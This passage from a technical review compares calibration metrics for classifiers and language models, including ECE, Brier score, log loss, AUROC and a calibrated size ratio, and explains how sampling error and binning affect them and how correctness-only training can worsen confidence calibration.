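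Flores and colleagues also express the log-loss weighting in terms of log-odds. Log loss gives equal weight to equal steps in ln(t/(1 − t)), the log-odds of the threshold t. The thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 cover 2.2 units of log-odds, those from 0.9 to 0.99 cover 2.4, and those from 0.99 to 0.999 cover 2.3. Log loss therefore gives the three ranges about the same weight, while the Brier score gives them 40%, 9% and 0.9% of its total. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several probabilities into one, checked the log-loss weighting by simulation. For a simple average of the probabilities, the weighted threshold losses and a betting game gave the same shortfall, 0.0891 bits per round.

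A confident-error rate uses much less information than either score. It is one of the two shares in L(t), measured at a single threshold, and it ignores correct answers that the user rejects. A model can reduce this rate to zero by never stating a confidence as high as t.

A model can improve while making more confident errors. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and gives each a confidence of 0.7. It then learns to separate them into 500 at 0.98, of which 490 are right, and 500 at 0.42, of which 210 are right. It is perfectly calibrated both times. Errors at 0.95 or above rise from 0 to 10, but the loss for a user with a threshold of 0.95 falls from 0.035 to 0.020, because this user can now accept 490 right answers. A count of confident errors should therefore be compared with the number expected under perfect calibration, which is the sum of 1 − pᵢ over the answers at or above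 the threshold, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i. In this example, the expected number is also 10.

### When proper scores can disagree

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends plotting the loss at every threshold, a graph called a Murphy curve. The paper includes the factor of 2 in the loss, so the area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster has the better score under every proper rule, because each rule adds up the same losses with different weights. Two proper scores can therefore rank two forecasters differently only if their curves cross.

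One example comes from a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss was infinite, against Trinity's 0.587, because at least once it had given zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten considered this kind of penalty unacceptable because it makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin".

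A few extreme misses can make the Brier score and log loss disagree even when no penalty is infinite. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. One of them ranked third by Brier score but last by log loss, because this person often gave extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, though it could easily have been different with so few people and events.

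Merkle and Steyvers also tried a weighting that peaks at high thresholds. The forecaster who came first under it was sixth by Brier score.

Flores and colleagues explain that AUROC for a calibrated model also depends on the average of the same threshold losses, taken at the model's own confidence levels. The model's outputs therefore determine which thresholds count, whether or not any user would choose them.

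### Two examples with 1,000 answers

In the first pair of columns below, training makes a model more accurate and more confident. It starts with 600 of 1,000 answers right and a confidence of 0.90 on every answer, and ends with 750 right and a confidence of 0.99 on every answer. In the second pair, accuracy stays at 70% and the confidences spread out. The model starts with a confidence of 0.80 on every answer. It ends with 0.99 on 500 answers, of which 470 are right, and 0.48 on the other 500, of which 230 are right.

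| Measure | Accuracy rises: before | After | Confidences spread out: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Brier score | 0.330 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.154 |
| Log loss | 0.984 | 1.159 | 0.639 | 0.488 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.786 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| CSR | 4.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
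| Errors at 0.80 or above | 400 | 250 | 300 | 30 |
| Errors at 0.90 or above | 400 | 250 | 0 | 30 |
| Errors at 0.95 or above | 0 | 250 | 0 | 30 |
| Errors that calibration allows at 0.95 or above | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of a user with threshold 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.238 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

#### Accuracy rises

Errors fall from 400 to 250, a factor of 0.625. The Brier penalty for each error grows by a factor of 1.21, so the total Brier penalty for errors shrinks. The log penalty for each error doubles, so the total log penalty for errors grows by a factor of 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. Each error's contribution to CSR grows by a factor of 10, so the score rises from 4 to 25.

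Every user with a threshold of 0.90 or below is better off, because they accept all the answers both times and fewer are wrong. Every user with a higher threshold is worse off. Most of them used to reject everything, and now those with thresholds up to 0.99 accept 250 wrong answers. Under the Brier weighting, the gains up to 0.90 total 0.122 and the losses above it total 0.037, so the score improves by 0.085. Under the log weighting, the gains total 0.345 and the losses 0.520, so the score gets worse by 0.175.

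The two scores differ on whether calibration itself improved. The reliability term of the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.058, while the reliability term of log loss rises from 0.311 to 0.596. Log loss penalizes the same gap between confidence and accuracy far more heavily when the confidence is close to 1.

The trained model has a better ECE than the original if it makes fewer than 310 errors at 0.99 confidence, and a better Brier score if it makes at most 336. Log loss improves only with 212 or fewer errors, and CSR only with fewer than 40. A calibrated model would make about 10 errors at this confidence level.

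Whether confident errors increase depends on the threshold used to count them, so the count alone can't show whether the model improved. At 0.90 the count falls by 150, but at 0.95 it rises from zero to 250. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report either a large improvement or a severe deterioration.

#### Confidences spread out

Here ECE, both proper scores and AUROC all improve, and even the mean confidence on wrong answers drops from 0.80 to 0.53. But the model now makes 30 errors at confidence 0.95 or above, six times as many as calibration allows.

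Only users with thresholds between 0.94 and 0.99 are worse off. The model gives the confident group a confidence of 0.99, but only 94% of the answers in that group are right, so these users accept answers that aren't reliable enough for them. At a threshold of 0.95 the harm is slight, because the group's accuracy is just below the threshold. At 0.99, where accepting a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.032.

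The proper scores improve because other users gain much more. Under the Brier weighting, the gains total 0.067 and the harm 0.001. Under log loss, they total 0.180 and 0.029. Log loss gives far more weight to high thresholds than the Brier score does, but it still averages over all thresholds, so it can improve even when the model makes more confident errors than its stated confidences allow.

Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the loss only over thresholds that users could plausibly have. They developed this for medicine, where critics had complained that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. In both examples, averaging over thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 reveals a problem that the Brier score misses. The average loss rises from 0.033 to 0.236 when accuracy rises, and from 0.039 to 0.041 when the confidences spread out. The second increase should be small, since many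 users in that range benefit.

### The general conditions

Three kinds of change can improve a score while adding errors at high confidence.

A score can improve while confident errors increase when accuracy rises faster than confidence. If an overconfident model gives all its answers the same confidence, ECE falls whenever accuracy rises by more than confidence does, provided the model remains overconfident. Yet for any threshold between the old confidence and the new one, the number of confident errors rises from zero to the total number of errors. Whether a proper score improves depends mainly on whether the error rate falls by a larger factor than the penalty per error rises. Training that rewards only correct answers can raise both accuracy and confidence in this way.

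Spreading out the confidences has a similar effect without changing accuracy. It can add resolution, and a proper score improves as long as resolution rises by more than the reliability term does. In the example above, resolution under the Brier score rises from 0 to 0.058. Stating higher confidences normally leads to some additional confident errors, even for a perfectly calibrated model, like the one with 10 errors. Only the errors beyond what calibration allows indicate overconfidence.

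Training can also reduce overconfidence on most answers while increasing it on a few. Suppose the model that gives 0.80 confidence to all 1,000 answers, and is right on 700, is trained further. It now gives 980 answers a confidence of about 0.704, which matches their accuracy, but gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.99 and is right on only half of them. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the Brier score improves from 0.220 to 0.214. Log loss hardly changes (0.639 to 0.641). Errors at 0.95 confidence or above rise from 0 to 10, whereas a calibrated model would average 0.2 errors on 20 answers given 0.99.

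ECE is especially weak in this situation because a group that makes up 2% of the answers can add at most 0.02 to it, however wrong the group's confidences are.

The opposite disagreement also occurs. When Li and colleagues gave their log-failure detectors a history of 30 entries instead of 5, ECE worsened from 0.13 to 0.17, but mean confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.98 to 0.90. Someone who used ECE alone would have preferred the 5-entry version, even though it was more confident in its wrong answers.

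### What the calibrated size ratio adds

CSR measures how many times as many answers a calibrated model would need to make the same number of errors at the same confidence, which is where its name comes from. In the example where accuracy rises, the trained model makes 250 errors in 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.99. A calibrated model would need 25,000 answers at that confidence to make 250 errors, so CSR is 25.

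Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE puts no limit on CSR. For any set of N answers with at least one error, they show how to assign confidences that make ECE smaller than 1/N and CSR as large as they choose. They set one wrong answer aside and give the others confidences that match the accuracy in their bins, so the ECE of those answers is zero. They then give the wrong answer they set aside a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. (If any right answers have a confidence of exactly 1, it must be lowered very slightly to keep CSR defined.) This single error adds less than 1/N to ECE but 1/(Nδ) to CSR. With 1,000 answers and a δ of one in a million, ECE is below 0.001 and CSR is at least 1,000.

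The proof is correct, but it depends entirely on a single answer. That answer adds at most 0.001 to the Brier score and about 0.014 to log loss, so neither proper score would rise much either. Whether they should rise more depends on how the confidence will be used. One error in 1,000 answers is strong evidence against a claimed error rate of one in a million, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on that claim. The error matters very little to someone who treats all confidence above 0.95 alike.

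#### Tests on artificial data

Even a calibrated model will rarely have a CSR of exactly 1, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues derive how much it varies by chance. For a calibrated answer at confidence p, the contribution is 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, which has a variance of p/(1 − p). The standard deviation of CSR is therefore

σ = (1/N) √(Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where the sum covers right and wrong answers alike. Dividing CSR − 1 by σ shows how surprising the result would be if the model were calibrated. In the example where confidences spread out, σ is 0.22 after training, so a CSR of 3.5 is about 11 standard deviations too high. The paper converts this number into a "risk probability". The name is misleading, because the figure is the chance that a calibrated model would have had a lower CSR, which is different from the chance that this model is overconfident.

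To test the method, they generated confidences from ten distributions and used eight rules to decide which answers were right, making some simulated models calibrated, some overconfident and some underconfident. They ran each combination of distribution and rule 100 times, with 1,000 answers per run, for a total of 8,000 runs. When the true accuracy was half the stated confidence, CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 in every run. For underconfident models, this happened in at most 3% of runs for any distribution.

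Milder overconfidence was harder to detect when many confidences were close to 1, which is when people most need a warning about confident errors. With one such distribution, CSR passed the mark for one standard deviation in 74% of runs and the mark for three in only 26%. The standard deviation for that distribution was about 89, so even a CSR of 50 could have occurred by chance.

A low CSR in a small test is also weak evidence of safety. For calibrated confidences from another distribution concentrated near 1, the average CSR over 100 runs of 100 answers each was 0.48, although its expected value is 1. Most runs contained none of the rare errors that would have raised the average.

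#### Fifteen real datasets

Martin-Maroto and colleagues then used fifteen standard classification datasets, on subjects such as income, medical diagnosis and image recognition. The models were ensembles of decision trees built with XGBoost, so the results don't show how often language models have the problem. They compared the original confidences with those produced by two common recalibration methods, both fitted to separate data. Platt scaling passes the confidences through a smooth S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression replaces them with a rising series of steps chosen to minimize squared error.

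CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 in six of the fifteen datasets with the original confidences, in three after Platt scaling and in eleven after isotonic regression. (One dataset, on wine quality, counts as risky all three times with identical figures, so recalibration apparently had no effect on it.)

On the adult income dataset, a score improved while confident errors became a problem. The predictions were the same throughout, and about 84% were right.

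| Adult income data | ECE | Brier score | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.0303 | 0.1066 | 0.95 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.0119 | 0.0916 | 33,202 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.0194 | 0.0947 | 0.92 |

Someone choosing by ECE or the Brier score would pick isotonic regression, which can assign a confidence of exactly 1 to predictions that turn out to be wrong. This happens when every prediction on the top step of its fitted curve is right in the data used for fitting, but some later predictions on that step are wrong. Platt scaling is slightly worse on both scores but avoids the problem because its curve never reaches 1. The same thing happened with particle physics data, where isotonic regression improved ECE from 0.011 to 0.004 and the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.112, while CSR rose from 1.07 to 2,001.

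#### Weaknesses of the ratio

The size of these numbers means little. CSR is undefined at a confidence of 1, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues replaced every 1 with 1 − 10⁻⁸. In a test set of 15,000, one error at that value adds about 6,700 to CSR, and five such errors would account for the whole figure of 33,202. With 1 − 10⁻⁶, the same five errors would have added about 333 in total. The paper reports that this choice does not seem to affect the risk probability as long as the adjustment is very small, which is a reason to report how surprising a CSR is as well as its value.

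CSR can also miss miscalibration, because underconfidence in some answers can offset overconfidence in others. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.75. The two halves contribute 1.5 and 0.5, which average to a CSR of 1, even though ECE is 0.15. CSR is also not a proper score, so it is a poor training target. A model could get the lowest possible value by giving every answer a confidence of 0, because correct answers carry no penalty.

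Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of usefulness, confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the share of total confidence placed on correct answers. It equals ordinary accuracy when all confidences are equal. In the example where confidences spread out, it rises from 0.70 to 0.78. But it also rose for the income data after isotonic regression, from 0.870 to 0.893, so using it alone does not guard against confident errors.

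Log loss has the same problem at a confidence of 1, but it is less severe. Replacing 1 with 1 − 10⁻⁶ gives a wrong answer a log penalty of 13.8, and replacing it with 1 − 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4. Moving from the first value to the second increases the log penalty by a third and multiplies the CSR penalty by 100. Language models that report confidence as a whole percentage can report 100%, and the evaluator's replacement value largely determines CSR for those answers.

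## Sampling error and binning as sources of disagreement

The disagreements described so far would remain even with unlimited test questions. Real tests have a few hundred or a few thousand, so every published score is an estimate, and some measures are harder to estimate than others. The Brier score is a plain average over answers, so it is right on average at any sample size. ECE is too high on average when a model is well calibrated, and a count of confident errors may depend on two or three answers. Chance alone can therefore move two measures in opposite directions after training.

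### Why a calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher sorts the answers into ten bins of 100, each with a true accuracy near 0.8. The observed accuracy in each bin varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

The mean absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so a standard deviation of about 0.04 produces an average gap of about 0.032 between a bin's confidence and accuracy. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.03 instead of zero.

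For B equally full bins, n answers and accuracy a, the same reasoning gives

expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ 0.80 × √(B a(1 − a) / n).

The table shows the result for 1,000 answers.

| Bins in use | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

If training raises a model's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95 and the model is perfectly calibrated before and after, its ECE with ten bins falls from about 0.040 to 0.017. If a calibrated model that always gave 0.8 confidence instead learns to use ten slightly different confidence levels, its ECE rises from about 0.01 to 0.03, although its Brier score would improve slightly because resolution has risen.

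The bias almost disappears when the true gaps are large, because chance then rarely changes their sign. A model that is overconfident by 0.10 in every bin has an expected ECE very close to 0.10. If training removed this overconfidence completely, measured ECE would fall only from 0.10 to 0.03.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in calibration error estimates for image classifiers. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten trained classifiers and generated artificial test results from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. They calculated the error from squared gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of absolute ones. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 0.02, and with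 fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10.

The bias can also lead people to choose a worse model. In an image-classification experiment from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), someone who wanted a calibration error below 0.015 could use a recalibration method with 100 bins if they corrected for the bias. Without the correction, they could use only 15 bins, and the resulting model had a 13% higher mean squared error.

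Language models are often tested on far fewer questions. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, asked four open models for their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, ECE was 0.373 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.139 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.090 for Qwen-3-8B and 0.072 for Qwen-3-14B. After allowing for sampling error, they found significant miscalibration only in Llama-2. By the formula above, a calibrated model that was right 80% of the time and used five confidence levels equally often would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 100 questions. The other three models could still be miscalibrated, since such a small test can miss a large error.

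### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Splitting a bin in two can raise ECE but never lower it, because opposite errors that cancelled in the original bin may fall in different bins. So 20 equal-width bins give an ECE at least as high as ten do on the same answers. With a single bin, ECE is the absolute value of the overconfidence gap. With one answer per bin, it is the average of |p − y|, which is 0.32 for a calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that the arbitrary choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

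Using too few bins hides real calibration errors. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other half 0.99, with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.95. Each group is off by 0.04, in opposite directions. If both groups fall in one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.945 and ECE is zero, even though the error rate at 0.99 confidence is 5%, five times the 1% that confidence implies.

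Whether the groups share a bin can depend on how the software assigns values that fall on a bin boundary, which papers seldom report. With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of exactly 0.90 is on a boundary. This model's ECE is 0.04 if the software puts that value in the lower bin and zero if it puts it in the upper bin. Few image classifiers produce values exactly on a boundary, but a language model that outputs its confidence as round percentages often does.

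Bins of equal width also fill unevenly. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon and colleagues (2019) note that neural networks are usually very confident, so one or two bins typically account for most of the ECE. The alternative is to set the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that these equal-count bins consistently gave less bias. Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so the rankings depended heavily on the number of bins even when the bins had equal counts.

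Equal-count bins work poorly when many answers share the same confidence. If a calibrated model gives 600 of 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.95, the software can make ten bins of 100 only by splitting those 600 answers arbitrarily. For these answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy due to chance then rises from about 0.007, with all 600 in one bin, to 0.017. If a model states only a few confidence values, it makes more sense to give each value its own bin. Opposite errors at different confidence levels then can't cancel, although the measured accuracy for rarely used values will still be noisy.

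### Estimating calibration error without bins

Researchers can remove most of the bias from squared gaps. The squared gap in a bin is the average of the products (pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. The products from these self-pairs are never negative, so they add a positive amount even when the model is calibrated. Sun and colleagues leave out the self-pairs. The chance errors of two different answers are independent, so the remaining products average zero for a calibrated model.

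No such correction can fully remove the bias from estimates of ECE, because ECE measures absolute gaps. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model whose confidence is always 0.5 and whose true accuracy is θ. The expected value of any estimate based on n right-or-wrong labels is a polynomial in θ. The true calibration error, |θ − 0.5|, is not a polynomial because it has a sharp corner at θ = 0.5, so no estimate can match it on average for every θ.

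They instead developed an estimator that tends to be too low, so that a positive result is better evidence of miscalibration. It builds on the fact that reliability equals the improvement in a proper score from the best possible relabelling. (Luciana Ferrer and Daniel Ramos base their alternative to ECE on the same comparison.) The researcher divides the answers into five parts and fits a recalibration function to four of them. For each answer i in the remaining part, this function gives a corrected confidence gᵢ. After every part has had its turn, the estimate is

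V-ECE = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if gᵢ is below pᵢ, −1 if it is above, and 0 if they are equal. A negative total counts as zero.

Suppose the model states 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. If the function returns anything below 0.9, these answers contribute 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average, which is the true gap. If it returns something above 0.9, they contribute −0.1. The function only has to find the direction of the error, and its mistakes can only lower the expected total. Because it never sees the labels used to score it, it can't mistake their chance variation for miscalibration. (Replacing negative totals with zero can push the average slightly above the true error when that error is tiny.)

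The same sum can be split into an overconfident part, from answers with gᵢ below pᵢ, and an underconfident part, from answers with gᵢ above pᵢ. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the overconfident part is a version of PCE without bins. Berta and colleagues define overconfidence relative to whichever of two outcomes the model favours, so their split differs for confidences below 0.5. In their simulations, the method found no underconfidence in a purely overconfident model and divided the error evenly for a model with equal amounts of both.

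Berta and colleagues tested the V-ECE estimator on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. To know the true calibration error, they fitted a separate model to each classifier's results, treated its output as the true probabilities, and drew new labels from them. Most methods that used the same answers for fitting and scoring overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69 to 98% of the tests, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34%. The default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true error. A version with a simpler recalibration function was slightly more accurate, and ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default.

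The default version typically recovered only 37% of the squared calibration error, so its estimates of the reliability term can be far too low. Conventional estimators were also better at ranking a dataset's eight classifiers by absolute error, because a bias shared by all eight classifiers doesn't change their order. Training can change a language model's accuracy and the number of confidence levels it uses, so we can't assume the bias is the same before and after training. The benchmark included no language models, and many of its classifiers were already well calibrated.

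### Confident errors are rare

Small tests are especially unreliable for claims about how often a model is wrong when it is highly confident. If a model is wrong on a share r of its answers above some confidence threshold, the chance of seeing no errors in m such answers is (1 − r)ᵐ. For r = 0.01, this chance falls below 5% only when m reaches 299, so a researcher needs about 300 answers without an error to claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. With one error, the same claim requires 473 answers. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers without an error.

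These numbers include only answers above the threshold. If the model gives a fifth of its answers a confidence of at least 0.95, a test needs about 1,500 questions to produce 300 confident answers.

Showing that confident errors have become more common takes even more data. Suppose a model makes 5 confident errors in 1,000 answers before training and 10 in another 1,000 afterwards. If the two counts are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about √15, or 3.9, so an increase of 5 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 0.5% to 1%, a researcher would need about 4,700 answers from each version of the model.

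Log loss depends heavily on rare, confident errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.999, but its true accuracy on such answers is 0.99. Its expected log loss is 0.070. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 answers is wrong, in which case the measured log loss is only 0.001. A model can therefore get a low log loss on a small test just because it happened to make no confident errors there.

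### Telling a real change from noise

For scores that average a penalty over answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question. Let dᵢ be the penalty on question i after training minus the penalty before, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The standard error is

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))],

and a 95% interval for the change is d̄ ± 1.96 SE. This works for both the Brier score and log loss, though a few very large log penalties can make the interval unreliable in small tests.

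Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one version of a model is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels. If the two sets of penalties vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated change. (Miller's worked example says that it falls by a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

Suppose a model's Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.195 on the same 1,000 questions, and the per-question penalties have a standard deviation of 0.25 in both tests. Treating the tests as independent gives an interval for the change from −0.037 to +0.007, which includes zero. If the penalties in the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the paired interval runs from −0.025 to −0.005, so the improvement is probably real.

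Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Several answers to one question are also related, so he averages them into one score per question. *evalci* (2026) presents software for paired and clustered comparisons, and notes that two test scores for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

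AUROC and ECE aren't averages over single answers, so researchers usually estimate their sampling error with a bootstrap. They draw n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keep both versions' confidences and labels for each question. They then compute the change in every measure, repeat the whole process thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of each measure's changes as its interval. If the interval for ECE contains only improvements while the interval for AUROC includes zero, the data don't show that the two measures disagree.

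The bootstrap fails for two of the most important measures here, confident errors and ECE. If a test contains no confident errors, every resample also contains none, so the interval runs from zero to zero however few answers there were. The calculation that led to 300 answers avoids this problem. With ECE, resampling carries over the chance gaps in the original bins as if they were real and adds further noise. For the calibrated model with ten bins, ECE averages 0.032 in the original test and about 0.045 in the resamples. Sun and colleagues confirmed in simulations that bootstrap intervals for calibration error contain the true value too rarely, especially when that error is small.

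### Errors in the parts of the Brier score

The Brier score itself is unbiased, but its reliability and resolution terms are both too high on average, because chance differences between bins look like miscalibration and also like useful variation in accuracy. In the example with ten bins of 100, the reliability term of the calibrated model averages 0.04² = 0.0016 instead of zero. Resolution is too high by nearly the same amount, so the two errors almost cancel in the total. To correct reliability, Ferro and Fricker proposed in 2012 to subtract

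Σₖ (nₖ / n) · aₖ(1 − aₖ) / (nₖ − 1),

where bin k has nₖ answers and an accuracy of aₖ. They subtract nearly the same amount from resolution.

Siegert derived standard errors for the terms and checked them on the earlier six-situation forecasting example, where the true reliability term exceeds the true resolution term by only about 0.005. In 100 simulated tests of 250 forecasts each, the estimates had standard deviations of about 0.012 for reliability and 0.008 for resolution, so a single test could easily have shown resolution above reliability and made a useless forecast look useful. Error bars of two standard deviations contained the true value in 91 to 97 of the 100 tests, so the formulas work reasonably well.

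Even thousands of forecasts may be too few to measure a small reliability term. Siegert analysed ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be at least 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction lowered the reliability term from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so the remaining miscalibration was indistinguishable from zero.

Comparing the terms separately can still reveal a difference that isn't apparent in the total score. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops formal tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination, the paper's counterpart of resolution. When the tests were applied to professionals' and consumers' forecasts of US inflation, the total scores typically didn't differ significantly and calibration was similar, but the professionals were significantly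 better at discrimination. The method assumes that both forecasters predict the same outcomes, which isn't the case when a language model grades its own answers before and after training.

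## Experiments that train models only to be correct

Guo and colleagues gave an early explanation of how a model can become more accurate while its log loss gets worse, as their 110-layer image classifier did. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence, and it then makes its remaining mistakes on new images with that extra confidence. They also found that a stronger penalty on large network weights kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options of exam questions with how often each option was right. The two matched closely before post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and much less well afterwards. But that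 post-training relied on human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a reward for correctness alone would do.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Only base models (those without post-training) that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably well calibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss used in pretraining. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower its log loss, so training should reduce the mismatch. A reward for correct answers does not push the model's probabilities to match its accuracy in this way.

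### Reliability and resolution are best at different times

Worse calibration matters less if relabelling the confidences can repair it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tracked two parts of log loss while an 18-layer network learned to classify images: the reliability term and what the paper calls refinement error, which is the uncertainty term minus resolution. The labels were fixed, so the uncertainty term was constant and refinement error fell exactly when resolution rose. Resolution was still improving after log loss had started to get worse. Neither part was at its best when log loss was lowest.

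They also analyse a simple case in which a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. Expertise, as they call it, measures how well the classifier's direction lines up with the best possible one, and the confidence level measures the length of its weight vector. Refinement error depends only on expertise, and the reliability term is zero exactly when the two quantities are equal. Training that lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction therefore only adds overconfidence, which can be removed by dividing the weights by the right constant.

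This suggests choosing when to stop training by resolution and correcting the confidences afterwards. Berta and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one fitted number. On image data, their method generally gave a lower test log loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then applying the same correction. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, though results on small ones were unclear.

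The distinction between reliability and resolution is still useful for a language model that grades its own answers, even though the uncertainty term changes with the model's accuracy. If training for correctness damages reliability, a correction fitted afterwards can repair it, but the correction cannot restore lost resolution.

### Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems

The most detailed experiment comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to each question and gives each a reward r, here 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates an advantage for each answer,

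advantage = (r − m) / σ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward ignores confidence, so this is correctness-only training.

They trained for about 120 steps with eight sampled answers per problem, then tested the model on MATH-500 and four sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, and AMC 2023 and 2024. They measured confidence in two ways, from token probabilities and by asking the model to state a number after its answer. The table averages the five benchmarks. Accuracy differs between the two methods because asking for a number changes the prompt.

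| Measure | Token probability: before | After | Stated confidence: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

(The paper prints an average ECE of 0.248 after training and an average AUROC of 0.796 before it, both for token probabilities. Its own five columns average 0.263 and 0.776, so the table uses those.)

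ECE improved on every benchmark for both kinds of confidence, while average AUROC got worse. After training, the model's stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on MATH-500 it was slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.475). Someone looking only at ECE would have concluded that the model had gotten better at judging its own answers.

Most of the ECE gain probably comes from accuracy, which rose by 11 percentage points with each method. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves. Confidence also rose, but by less than accuracy, and as described earlier, a score can improve in this way while confident errors increase. The paper doesn't count confident errors at any threshold, so we can't tell whether they increased here.

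The drop in AUROC is more convincing for stated confidence than for token probabilities. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled four answers to each. If the 120 answers were independent, AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05. The standard error of the average change over all five benchmarks is roughly 0.03, or more if answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The drop of 0.027 with token probabilities could easily be chance, while the drop of 0.077 with stated confidence is less likely to be and appeared on all five benchmarks.

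### The problem with the PCE figures

Ma and colleagues rely mainly on PCE for their claim that training made the model more overconfident. With token probabilities, PCE rose on all five benchmarks. (Their text gives the rise from 0.312 to 0.362 as a result for AIME 2024, but those are the five-benchmark averages. The AIME 2024 figures are 0.431 and 0.505.)

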